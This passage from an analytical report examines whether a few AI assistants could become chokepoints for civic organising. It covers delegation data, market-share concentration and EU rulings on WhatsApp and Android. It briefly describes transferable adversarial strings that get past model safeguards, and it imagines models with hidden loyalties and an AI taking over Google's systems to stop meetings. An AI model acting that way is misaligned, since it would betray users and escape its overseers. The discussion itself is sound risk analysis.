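Of the steps in coordinating, people most readily give an AI the task of finding others with the same complaint, which is also where an unnoticed omission would do the most harm. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that search use within ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year, but it did not give the starting level.

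Search engines also show AI answers to people who never chose to use an assistant. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary. Google tends to show summaries for particular kinds of question, which may explain part of the difference. These figures still measure reliance better than user counts do, because someone who reads a summary and clicks on nothing sees only what Google's model selected, whether they accepted the answer or gave up.

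People who get news from chatbots still mostly use them alongside other sources. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents across the world had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, three percentage points more than a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, according to the institute's podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026). Press Gazette reports that weekly use ranged from 14% in South Korea to 4% in the UK, and stayed at 6% in the US. The question covered chatbots such as ChatGPT but not AI summaries in search engines. The 1% figure is the survey's closest measure of dependence, though even those people could presumably get news elsewhere.

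Across 27 countries, 4% of the survey's respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of everybody asked, including the large majority who never use chatbots for news. If about 10% use them, roughly two in five of those users say they often click, so The Decoder's heading that almost nobody clicks through is misleading. Among those who do click, 44% say they want to verify facts, a much larger share than among people who click from search engines or social media. These figures are self-reported, and Ross Arguedas warns that respondents may forget what they did or give the answer that sounds better.

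About a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a news source is. This goes further than asking for a summary, because a reader who lets an assistant decide which newspapers to trust loses a way to catch the assistant's own mistakes. Asking chatbots to judge sources ranks higher in places with lower press freedom or less trust in news, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. People there have good reason to want a second opinion on their news, and are more likely than most to need one that is independent.

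The people most likely to organise something may use chatbots more than average. Ross Arguedas says that use is concentrated among people with a strong interest in news, and that people on the far left and far right use chatbots for news more than those in the centre, which she attributes to their greater interest in news. An opponent who tried to keep activists from learning about each other through chatbots would therefore reach a larger share of them than of the general public. But these people also tend to follow many other sources, so they would be harder to fool for long.

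Distrust limits reliance too. Press Gazette reports that about a fifth of people worldwide trust AI chatbots' answers, compared with 37% who trust the news in general, and that only 6% of people in the UK trust the chatbots' answers. Trust is much higher among people who use chatbots for news. People who distrust chatbots mostly avoid them, so the low average is little evidence that users are cautious.

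### Messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* found that writing was the most common use at work. About two thirds of the messages about writing asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user had supplied. These users know what they meant to say and can compare the result with their own version, so they could notice if an assistant weakened "we will withhold the rent" to "we have some concerns", though they may not check carefully.

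A person whose assistant sorts and summarises incoming messages may never see the originals. The newest agents take on this work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots, agents that the company launched in September 2026 and opened to all its Plus subscribers that December. Users can connect a dot to their Google, Microsoft or iCloud email. OpenAI suggests that executives use a dot to "cut through the noise" of email and Slack, a workplace messaging service, and to point out decisions that others are waiting for.

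OpenAI has not said how many people use dots or how many messages dots summarise. Most users get them through paid plans, which had about 100 million subscribers in December, so perhaps one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users could have one. Meta's competing agent, Muse, gives a better idea of actual use. About three weeks after its launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

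The extra million people may have been reading things that Muse sent them without being asked. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". ABC Color's *OpenAI amplía a Europa Dots, sus agentes de IA para delegar tareas* (2026) reports that Muse had more than 600,000 daily users in the United States by December. That is a quick start for a new product, but a tiny number beside the billion people who use ChatGPT every month.

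### Dates and calendars

An agent can arrange a meeting only if it can see when people are free. A dot can read a connected calendar and point out clashes. OpenAI says that each dot will soon have its own email address, so that a user can copy it into a discussion about dates and have it find a time that suits everyone. The dot would then handle replies from people who never chose to use it. If the tenant copied her dot into a message to forty neighbours, all forty would send it the evenings they had free.

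One of OpenAI's examples for dots is a person organising a volunteer event, whose dot notices a scheduling conflict and helps rearrange the shifts. OpenAI evidently expects people to use agents for civic work as well as for groceries and sales calls. It presents the example as an illustration, and nobody has published a count of the meetings or shifts that agents have arranged.

Agents' ability to click through ordinary websites matters for scheduling because village halls and sports clubs seldom build connections for AI agents, though many have a booking page. Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's data centres and can keep working there after its user closes the app. OpenAI says it is working with website providers to let dots click through more sites, in addition to using ChatGPT's more than 10,000 plugins (ready-made connections to other services).

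OpenAI also says that a dot has become less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given, though it still checks before important actions. Fewer interruptions make an agent more useful, but they also make users more reliant on it, because each request for approval led the user to look at what the agent was doing. Approval is also limited as a safeguard because it covers only the actions an agent proposes. The tenant can refuse when the agent asks to send an invitation or book a room, but she has no chance to review an invitation that it never drafted.

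### Purchases

People use AI assistants for advice far more than they let them act on their behalf, and the gap is clearest in shopping. Sensor Tower found that referrals from generative AI to shopping websites rose in every major retail category between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. In a referral, the assistant sends a person to a shop's website, but the person decides whether to buy.

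Shoppers who use Rufus, the assistant inside Amazon's shop, buy something at nearly twice the rate of those who don't. Shoppers who ask detailed questions about a kettle may already have been closer to buying one, though NDTV Profit presents the difference as a sign that AI improves people's purchase decisions. The shoppers still placed the orders themselves, so the figure measures use of Rufus and perhaps some reliance on its advice.

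Agents can now also complete purchases. In the United States, a dot can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. The user reviews and approves every purchase, and Wallet hides the card details from both the agent and the shop. At its wider release in December 2026, only Plus and Pro subscribers in the US could use it. OpenAI has not published the number of purchases, so people outside the company don't know even roughly how many agents make.

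Surveys of what people expect to do fill the gap poorly. The payments publication PYMNTS found that 62% of American consumers expected to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years. Its chief executive, Karen Webster, interprets this mostly as a wish for faster browsing. In *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), she compares letting an agent choose and pay to handing all your keys to a parking attendant you have never met.

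A tenants' association makes few payments, so even if agent shopping spread rapidly, an opponent would gain little power over it beyond control of the deposit for the room. But people who get used to letting an agent choose and buy their groceries may let it book the room too.

### What happens when the assistant is gone

Dependence on a service is easier to observe when the service stops than while it works. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies that had just released news. Some investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to make sense of the news, and when it failed they waited instead of reading the announcements themselves or finding another assistant. Waiting probably did them little harm. People who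 needed to organise within the same few hours would have had more reason to switch to another means of communication, such as the telephone.

A longer interruption came in the spring of 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools to get around internet blocks.

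The recovery suggests that the programmers depended on ChatGPT for days at most, and that many regained access by getting around the ban. But the size of the fall is uncertain. In a later paper with data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The ban also came less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for anyone to have forgotten how to work without it. And everyone in Italy knew about the ban, which would not be true of hidden interference.

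Two days would still be too long for a tenant with a meeting on Thursday. The Italian case also involved skilled computer users who knew about VPNs (services that make a connection appear to come from another country), and other people might have taken longer.

People become more dependent if they lose the skills that an assistant replaces. Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version, designed to give hints instead of answers, largely removed the harm, so the loss came from letting the chatbot do the work.

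Skilled adults may lose abilities in a similar way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI during colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they got used to it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers compared two periods instead of running an experiment, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall.

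Solving equations and spotting growths take regular practice. Writing to neighbours and booking a hall are easier, and most adults could probably resume them within a day. For someone who had delegated these tasks for years, missing records might be a bigger problem than lost skills. If her assistant had always found the right people and remembered who was reliable, she would have no list of telephone numbers to use without it.

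### Organising

None of these figures measures the share of political or civic organising that passes through assistants. Companies count users, hours and subscribers, the Reuters Institute asks about news, and Chatterji and colleagues sorted conversations by broad topic. Organising a tenants' meeting would appear in these data, if at all, as a few messages under "writing" or "practical guidance". To estimate the delegated share *d*, a researcher would have to follow a sample of groups as they organised something and record whether each invitation, reply and booking went through an assistant.

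Until somebody does that, the premise is plausible for finding information, where a very large number of people already get what others have written through AI answers. It is weak for sending messages, scheduling and making payments. The agents that do these tasks had millions of users in late 2026, compared with more than a billion for the assistants that give advice.

Even a good national average would be a poor guide to how much a particular group depends on AI assistants, because one organiser may put nearly all of the group's business through an assistant even if the other members have never used one. Such a group can become dependent in an afternoon, if the organiser decides she is too busy to write the messages herself and has the assistant do it.

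## Concentration: how few companies and models stand behind the assistants

The third premise of the chokepoint argument is that few systems do the work people delegate. Published market shares support this premise. An organiser who hands her group's messages to an AI assistant most likely uses ChatGPT, though this is less likely now than in 2024. Concentration has fallen by every measure, but estimates of how far vary widely.

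### Shares of users

The longest series comes from Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), which counts each assistant's monthly users across its phone app and website. ChatGPT had 81% of the market in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*. Business Standard puts its share at 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026. Google's Gemini rose from 18.2% to 27.7% between December 2024 and May 2026, and Anthropic's Claude rose from 3% to 10.3% between December 2025 and May 2026. The other assistants listed (Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot) each had at most 3.3%.

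ChatGPT lost market share between December 2025 and May 2026 even though its monthly users grew from 1.05 billion to 1.11 billion. Over the same period, Gemini's users grew from 533 million to 662 million and Claude's from 60 million to 245 million. Dividing ChatGPT's users by its share gives a total market of about 2 billion in December and 2.4 billion in May. By that estimate, Gemini already had about 27% in December, so it gained only about one percentage point in 2026, and almost all of the 6.4 points ChatGPT lost went to Claude. A wave of Americans who left ChatGPT in March over its maker's military contract contributed to the shift.

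The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) turns such shares into one number by squaring each company's percentage and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five companies of equal size score 2,000. US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. For December 2024, the two leaders alone give

65.3² + 18.2² = 4,264 + 331 = 4,595.

The other companies shared the remaining 16.5% and could have added at most 272 points. For May 2026, the calculation is

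46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² + 38 (the five smaller assistants) = about 3,060.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large companies that would produce the same score. That number rose from about two to a little over three, and at the guidelines' threshold of 1,800 it would be between five and six. The guidelines are for judging mergers, and a regulator would first have to decide which products compete with each other, so the threshold is only a rough benchmark here.

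For the chokepoint argument, the number of people an assistant reaches matters as much as its market share. Someone who controlled ChatGPT in May 2026 would have had a smaller share of the market than in December 2024, but could have reached more people than ever. To reach two thirds of the market, they would have needed a second company as well.

### Visits, sessions and time

ChatGPT's lead is much larger when measured by activity than by number of users. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites at around 53%, down from roughly 76% a year earlier. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports later Similarweb figures, in which ChatGPT's share fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026. Over those eleven months, Gemini's share nearly doubled and Claude's quadrupled.

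Counts of website visits leave out apps, though most people use assistants on their phones. The marketing agency Graphite combined web visits with app sessions for six assistants. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 81.4% of the combined traffic in the third quarter of 2026 and that no competitor reached 10%.

| What is counted | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
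|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | December 2024 | 65.3% | 18.2% | not given | at least 4,595 |
| Monthly users | December 2025 | 52.8% | about 27% | 3% | at least 3,500 |
| Monthly users | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | about 3,060 |
| Website visits | October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 2.3% | at least 5,345 |
| Website visits | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | about 3,920 |
| Web and app sessions | July–September 2026 | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% | about 6,720 |

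Concentration has fallen even when measured by sessions. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* reports that ChatGPT's sessions grew by 24% in a year, while total sessions across all six assistants grew by 37%. ChatGPT's share must therefore have fallen from about 89% a year earlier. The article notes that Graphite had no reliable data on desktop apps and that it sells advice on how to appear in search results and AI answers, so it gains when clients think AI traffic is important. Graphite also left out Copilot and Meta AI, which makes ChatGPT's share look larger than it is.

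ChatGPT has a larger share of sessions than of users because its users come back more often. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but adds ten sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. Multiplying these averages by the user numbers for May would give ChatGPT roughly 70% of the time people spent with the three.

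Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude ranks third by users but is not one of these three, partly because so many people use it on the web.

A chokepoint has to carry much of the traffic, so session counts and time spent are better evidence for this premise than user counts. But most of those sessions have nothing to do with organising. Nobody has published market shares for the agents that send messages and book rooms, where a single company's position would matter most.

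### What the shares hide

The shares of users are percentages of 2.4 billion, which appears to be the sum of every assistant's users, so a person who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would be counted three times. If all forty households in the tenant's building used ChatGPT, twenty of them also used Gemini, and ten of those used Claude too, ChatGPT's share would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, even though every household used it. The actual number of people who use assistants must be between ChatGPT's 1.11 billion and 2.4 billion, so ChatGPT could reach anywhere from 46% to all of them.

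Many people use more than one assistant. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These add up to 116%, even though many Americans use no chatbot. Treating the answers as market shares gives an index of about 2,300, the lowest of any count here but still well above 1,800. "Ever use" is a weak measure because it counts someone who tried Copilot once the same as someone who opens ChatGPT every hour.

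The survey also shows how much usage the app and website figures miss. Copilot ranks third among Americans but has only 1.6% of the worldwide market in Business Standard's list. As Infobae explains, people use it inside Windows and Office without visiting a website. Programmers likewise use Claude through their own tools, and anyone can run DeepSeek's open model without using the company's site.

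Meta AI is probably the largest omission. Its 2.5% share amounts to about 60 million people, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that it had a billion monthly users across the company's apps, which include WhatsApp and Instagram. Many of them may only have tapped a button in a search bar. Even if all of them were counted, the index for May 2026 would fall to about 2,500, and three companies would still have more than 80% of the market.

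Google's position is also stronger than Gemini's share suggests. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* reports that AI summaries now appear in 62% of Google searches in the United States, and people can read them without opening Gemini. Google also supplies the operating system on most of the world's phones. About 81% of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70% of ChatGPT's and 61% of Claude's, according to Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*. It cites Seema Shah of Sensor Tower, who says that Android has probably contributed a good deal to Gemini's growth, but that Gemini also does well on iPhones, where Google lacks this advantage.

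India is an example of how this can affect a national market. Android runs on more than 90% of the country's smartphones, and in May 2026 Gemini had 31.6% of the assistant market, compared with ChatGPT's 45.6%. ChatGPT's share and lead were both smaller than they were worldwide, but the concentration index was slightly higher, at 3,200 or more, because Gemini's share was so large.

When users move from ChatGPT to Gemini, the concentration index falls, but they may become more dependent on one company. If a tenant already gets her phone, email, calendar and search engine from Google, making Gemini her assistant gives Google control of one more layer. If she used ChatGPT instead, she would be left without help only if both Google and OpenAI failed her, or if one failed in a way the other could not make up for.

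### Assistants that run on another company's model

Eight brands in a table of market shares can depend on fewer than eight independent models. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and began adding Anthropic's to its business version in 2025. Perplexity lets its subscribers choose between models from several developers. Counting Copilot's users as OpenAI's would raise the index for May 2026 by only about 150 points, because the figures miss most of Copilot's users.

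Apple's Siri is a larger case. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology, and those models would power a more personal Siri, among other features. The announcement did not include a price, but Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about a billion dollars a year. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, servers Apple designed to keep AI tasks private, even from its own staff.

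Under those terms, Google supplies the model but does not handle the conversations. If Gemini had a hidden tendency, perhaps to play down certain kinds of protest, Siri could inherit it unless Apple's further training happened to remove it. But Google could not read the tenant's message to her neighbours on Thursday morning and decide to delay it, nor could it change Siri's instructions, as Apple could. An AI that had taken over Google's systems would therefore gain much less power over Siri's users than over Gemini's.

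Assistants with different names may share a model, a company or a platform, and these cases differ. A shared model can carry the same flaw or hidden loyalty into many products, but the flaw or loyalty has to be there from training, before anyone knows which meeting it will have to stop. A shared platform gives its operator live control and a view of the traffic, so it is much easier to interfere with only one tenants' association on one evening through a platform than through a model alone.

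### Business use, cloud hosts and protocols

Companies build their own services on language models through programming interfaces, which let a program send text to a model and receive the answer. Market shares of assistants do not include this use. The hall that the tenant wants to rent may answer enquiries with such a program, and she cannot tell whose model it uses.

ChatGPT's lead does not extend to this layer. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on such interfaces, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These three shares give an index of about 2,770. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and based its estimate partly on a survey of American companies, so the ranking deserves some caution. The estimate still suggests that the same three developers lead both markets, in a different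 order.

Most of these services also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud interrupted both Perplexity and the encrypted messenger Signal. An organiser who lost her assistant that morning and turned to Signal would have found it disrupted too, because both depended on the same host. A cloud company can easily cause a visible outage like this, but to hinder one meeting and let everything else through, it would have to get inside its customer's software and understand what was passing through it.

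Protocols, the technical rules by which agents deal with other programs, are the layer nearly everyone now shares. With Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a business runs a small program, called a server, that lists what an agent can do there, such as look up free evenings or reserve a room. The assistant reads the list, picks an action and sends the request. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes a description of its abilities, which other agents use to decide whether to send it a task.

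Both companies have handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, and competitors including OpenAI and Microsoft support MCP. Wide use of one protocol does not by itself create a chokepoint. When the tenant's assistant asks the hall for a free evening, the request goes straight to the hall, and neither Anthropic nor the foundation sees it. A common protocol also makes it easier for a new assistant to offer what existing ones do.

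Email suggests how agent platforms may cause trouble. Anyone can run a mail server, but a few companies run most people's mailboxes and use spam filters to decide which messages arrive. Agent platforms have equivalent power through their lists of approved connections. A village hall may run a good MCP server and still be out of reach if the tenant's platform doesn't list it or warns her against it.

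### China

The published worldwide market shares evidently leave out most of the Chinese market, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their assistants. ByteDance's Doubao is not listed, and all the unlisted assistants together account for only 2.2%, or about 50 million people. Yet the Chinese research firm QuestMobile put Doubao at 172 million monthly users as early as September 2025, and DeepSeek at 145 million. On iPhones, Doubao had more monthly users than Gemini in early 2026, according to Business Standard.

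China has several large assistants, run by competing companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Ownership there may be no more concentrated than in the rest of the world, but all of these companies answer to the same government. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any public service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". Chinese regulators thus treat the capacity to help people act together as a risk in itself, consistent with King and colleagues' finding that censors removed social media posts that could lead to collective action.

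A user in Shanghai who distrusts Doubao can switch to DeepSeek and find the same subjects blocked, even though an index of market shares would show a competitive market. The chokepoint argument depends on how many independent decisions stand between an opponent and the users, and in China one authority can bind every provider. Other governments could produce the same result by law, and companies could produce it through a voluntary industry standard if they all applied it the same way.

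Chinese developers also make the market abroad less concentrated, because several of them release open-weight models, which people elsewhere can download and run without the developer's servers. The developer then has no live control over those copies, though they keep whatever dispositions the model acquired in training.

### Why separate brands may fail alike

A tenant who doubts her assistant can ask another one the same question. If each assistant overlooks flat 14 in one search out of ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it in one search out of a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, asking the second one won't help her.

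*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and on matching applicants to jobs. On one collection of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same design agreed more often. But the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they had different developers and designs. As assistants improve, a user may make fewer mistakes by relying on one, but be less likely to catch the remaining mistakes by consulting another.

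*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar resemblance between models' answers to questions without a right answer. The researchers asked each of 25 models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. Organisers who ask different assistants how to put pressure on a landlord may likewise get similar plans, which would be easier for the landlord to prepare for. They may also miss unusual tactics that no assistant suggests, without any intermediary having to suppress them.

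This similarity between assistants can also help an outsider manipulate them. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) developed strings of text that overcame the safeguards of small open models and found that many also worked on large companies' products. Someone who learned to word a message so that one assistant filed it as spam might be able to make several others do the same.

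None of these studies tested whether models share aims. Language models learn from much the same text by much the same methods, so they can make the same mistakes without coordinating. Correlated errors are evidence that several assistants could overlook the same neighbour by accident, but not that they would protect each other or obey a common instruction. To direct assistants from several companies, a single AI would need access to each company's systems or a hidden disposition in each company's models.

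The similarity between assistants also makes tampering easier to detect. If assistants usually give similar answers, one that someone has tampered with will differ from the others on the subjects the tampering affects. A user would have to compare assistants to notice, and comparing them would not help if someone had tampered with them all.

### Open markets or walled gardens

Whether concentration keeps falling depends largely on whether agents form an open web or walled gardens, the two outcomes Rothschild and colleagues forecast.

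On an open web, a new assistant can reach the same shops, halls and neighbours as established ones from its first day, so people give up little by switching to it. Their agents could also handle tedious parts of the move, such as comparing terms, filling in forms and transferring records. If switching is very easy and people find out that a company's assistant loses invitations, the company should lose customers quickly.

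In a walled garden, by contrast, an assistant's value depends on which businesses and people it can reach. Businesses build connections for the platforms with the most users, and users choose the platforms with the most connections, so the large platforms grow and the small ones disappear. The tenant might prefer a new assistant in every other way but keep her old one because the hall and half her neighbours deal only with that one.

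Events since 2024 support both forecasts. Claude quadrupled its users in five months, which would hardly have been possible if leaving another assistant were difficult, and rival companies have adopted the same protocols. Shopping looks different. According to Huang, generative AI sent more than 1.5% of visits to Walmart and Target after both had connected their shops to assistants. Amazon's share was lower because it restricts the programs AI companies use to read its site and keeps shoppers inside its own system. Walmart and Target reached the assistants' users through arrangements with particular companies, so they are not examples of an open web either.

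Most switching so far has also been between assistants that only chat. A person who asks Claude for a recipe instead of ChatGPT loses nothing important. An agent that has her contacts, her payment card and permission to write in her name is harder to replace, and too few people have such agents for anyone to know how readily they would switch.

The market might stay concentrated even if it is easy to switch assistants. Anyone can switch search engines in seconds for free, yet Google still handles about nine in ten searches worldwide, helped by its payments to phone makers and browser companies to be the default.

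## Exclusion: who can shut an assistant or its users out

The fourth premise of the chokepoint argument is that people can't replace their assistants quickly enough to matter. Whether they can depends partly on the companies that own the phones, messengers and shops an assistant works through, because those companies can block the assistant a person wants to switch to.

In 2025 and 2026, Meta kept other companies' assistants out of its messenger, Google kept them out of its phone operating system, and Amazon kept them out of its shop. Each case went before a regulator or a court. The results differ, but in all three, the company that owned the platform the assistant depended on could refuse it.

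### WhatsApp

Companies can connect their software to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. An airline might use it to answer passengers' questions. AI companies used it to let people message ChatGPT, Perplexity or a smaller assistant such as Luzia like any other contact. The assistant received what the user sent to it, but not the user's chats with other people.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban every general-purpose assistant except its own, Meta AI. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Teresa Ribera is in charge of competition policy at the European Commission, which had opened an investigation in December. On 4 March Meta let the other assistants back in for a fee. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, so they remained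 shut out in practice. Meta then offered a month of free access in May, according to *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (Hancock).

The Commission accepted neither offer. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). This was an interim measure, an emergency order the Commission can make before deciding whether a company broke the law. It had last used this power in 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover.

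Meta said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free while many European companies paid for it. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

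Meta's argument that assistants did not need WhatsApp is stronger against the chokepoint argument than it was in competition law. Throughout the ban, anyone who wanted ChatGPT could open its own app. Small companies that relied on WhatsApp to find users probably lost more. The ban also didn't stop people writing to each other, so a tenants' group on WhatsApp could have carried on as before. But many such groups organise on WhatsApp, and the ban left Meta running both the messenger and the only assistant available inside it.

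The case also suggests how quickly a regulator can restore access. Ribera wanted to act before the market "tipped" towards one company, and the Commission used its fastest tool. But the other assistants were still shut out, or faced a fee they couldn't afford, for almost five months.

### Android

A phone's operating system is harder to get around than a messaging app. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) points out that people generally carry only one mobile device, so a company that wants to serve them needs access to that device. Users can install several assistants on it, but the operating system's owner determines what each one can do.

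About 60% of mobile users in the European Union have an Android phone. On these phones, only Google's Gemini could wake at the sound of a phrase while the screen was off, look at what the user was doing, and carry out tasks in other apps. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants the same access, free of charge, including on Android phones made by other companies. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes duties on the largest platforms in advance, so regulators don't have to bring a separate case over each abuse.

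The order covers eleven features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups:

- **Calling up the assistant:** holding down the home button, or saying a wake phrase.
- **Understanding the situation:** data that apps have stored on the phone, suggestions based on what the user is doing, and live input from the microphone, camera and screen.
- **Acting:** tasks inside other apps, operating an app's screen as a person would, and changing the phone's settings.
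- **Computing:** using the models that Google installs on the phone, installing others, and running in the background.

The examples the Commission gives show how much of a person's communication such an assistant could handle.

| Part of the phone | What the assistant could do, if the user consents | Whom it would stand between |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Draft and send an email; find a detail in an old one, such as a flight number, and offer it when it is needed | The user and the people she corresponds with |
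| Calendar | Schedule a meeting | The user and the people she wants to meet |
| Messages | Send a message; suggest replies; propose a restaurant while two friends are chatting | The people in the conversation |
| Calls | Show the user relevant information during a call; translate speech as it happens | The caller and the person called |
| Other apps | Open an app in a separate window and work through it in the background, for instance to order food | The user and the business |

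This table includes most of the steps in organising a tenants' meeting. An assistant that now only drafts an invitation could also send it, watch for replies and put the date in the calendar. Other developers can choose whether their apps take part, but Google has to make its own apps available, including Gmail, Calendar, Messages and Phone.

Google keeps some control over who gets this access. It may require an assistant to pass a privacy and security certification for five of the eleven features: stored app data, context-aware suggestions, tasks inside other apps, screen operation and phone settings. Nearly everything in the table needs at least one of these. Google must publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

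Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the certification scheme hands back to Google much of the power the Commission meant to take away. Google may run the certification itself or approve another body to do it, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. Some conditions are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's actions could cause users serious and immediate harm. The article adds that the final decision dropped a plan to publish most of Google's progress reports automatically, so competitors will find it harder to spot unfair treatment.

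In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission ruled that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from access to its system. The article's most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the headphones, watches and other devices in the Apple case. That would be reasonable, because someone who took over an assistant with all eleven features could read the user's screen, listen through the microphone and send messages in her name.

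Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog that follows Apple closely, makes the security case against the order. It warns that assistants could send private data from the phone to their makers' servers, and that several assistants listening and working at once would drain the battery. It says most people have no idea what runs in the background on their computers, and predicts that the order will bring the same confusion to phones. It also claims that Google may apply no checks to the other assistants, which is wrong, given the certification scheme.

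Google and Apple both object to this kind of access, according to Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026). The order applies only to Google, but Apple responded to the Commission's draft in the spring because the Commission could later demand the same of the iPhone. Apple has resisted mainly by deciding not to release its new Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27, knowing that the Commission would find it non-compliant, according to the post. Google could similarly remove Gemini's special access in Europe, which would treat every assistant equally without giving rivals any more access.

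The order may also achieve little because nobody uses it. Daring Fireball calls this the most likely outcome, since AI companies would have to build a special version for Android phones in one part of the world. An earlier rule under the same law made Apple open the iPhone to other companies' browser engines, the software that turns code into the web pages people see, but no company had released one.

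Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at the same time. Until then, Android users in Europe can switch to another assistant within a minute, but it will be able to do less on their phones than Gemini.

### Amazon and Perplexity

In Europe, regulators ordered companies to let assistants in. In the United States, Amazon asked a court to help it keep one out.

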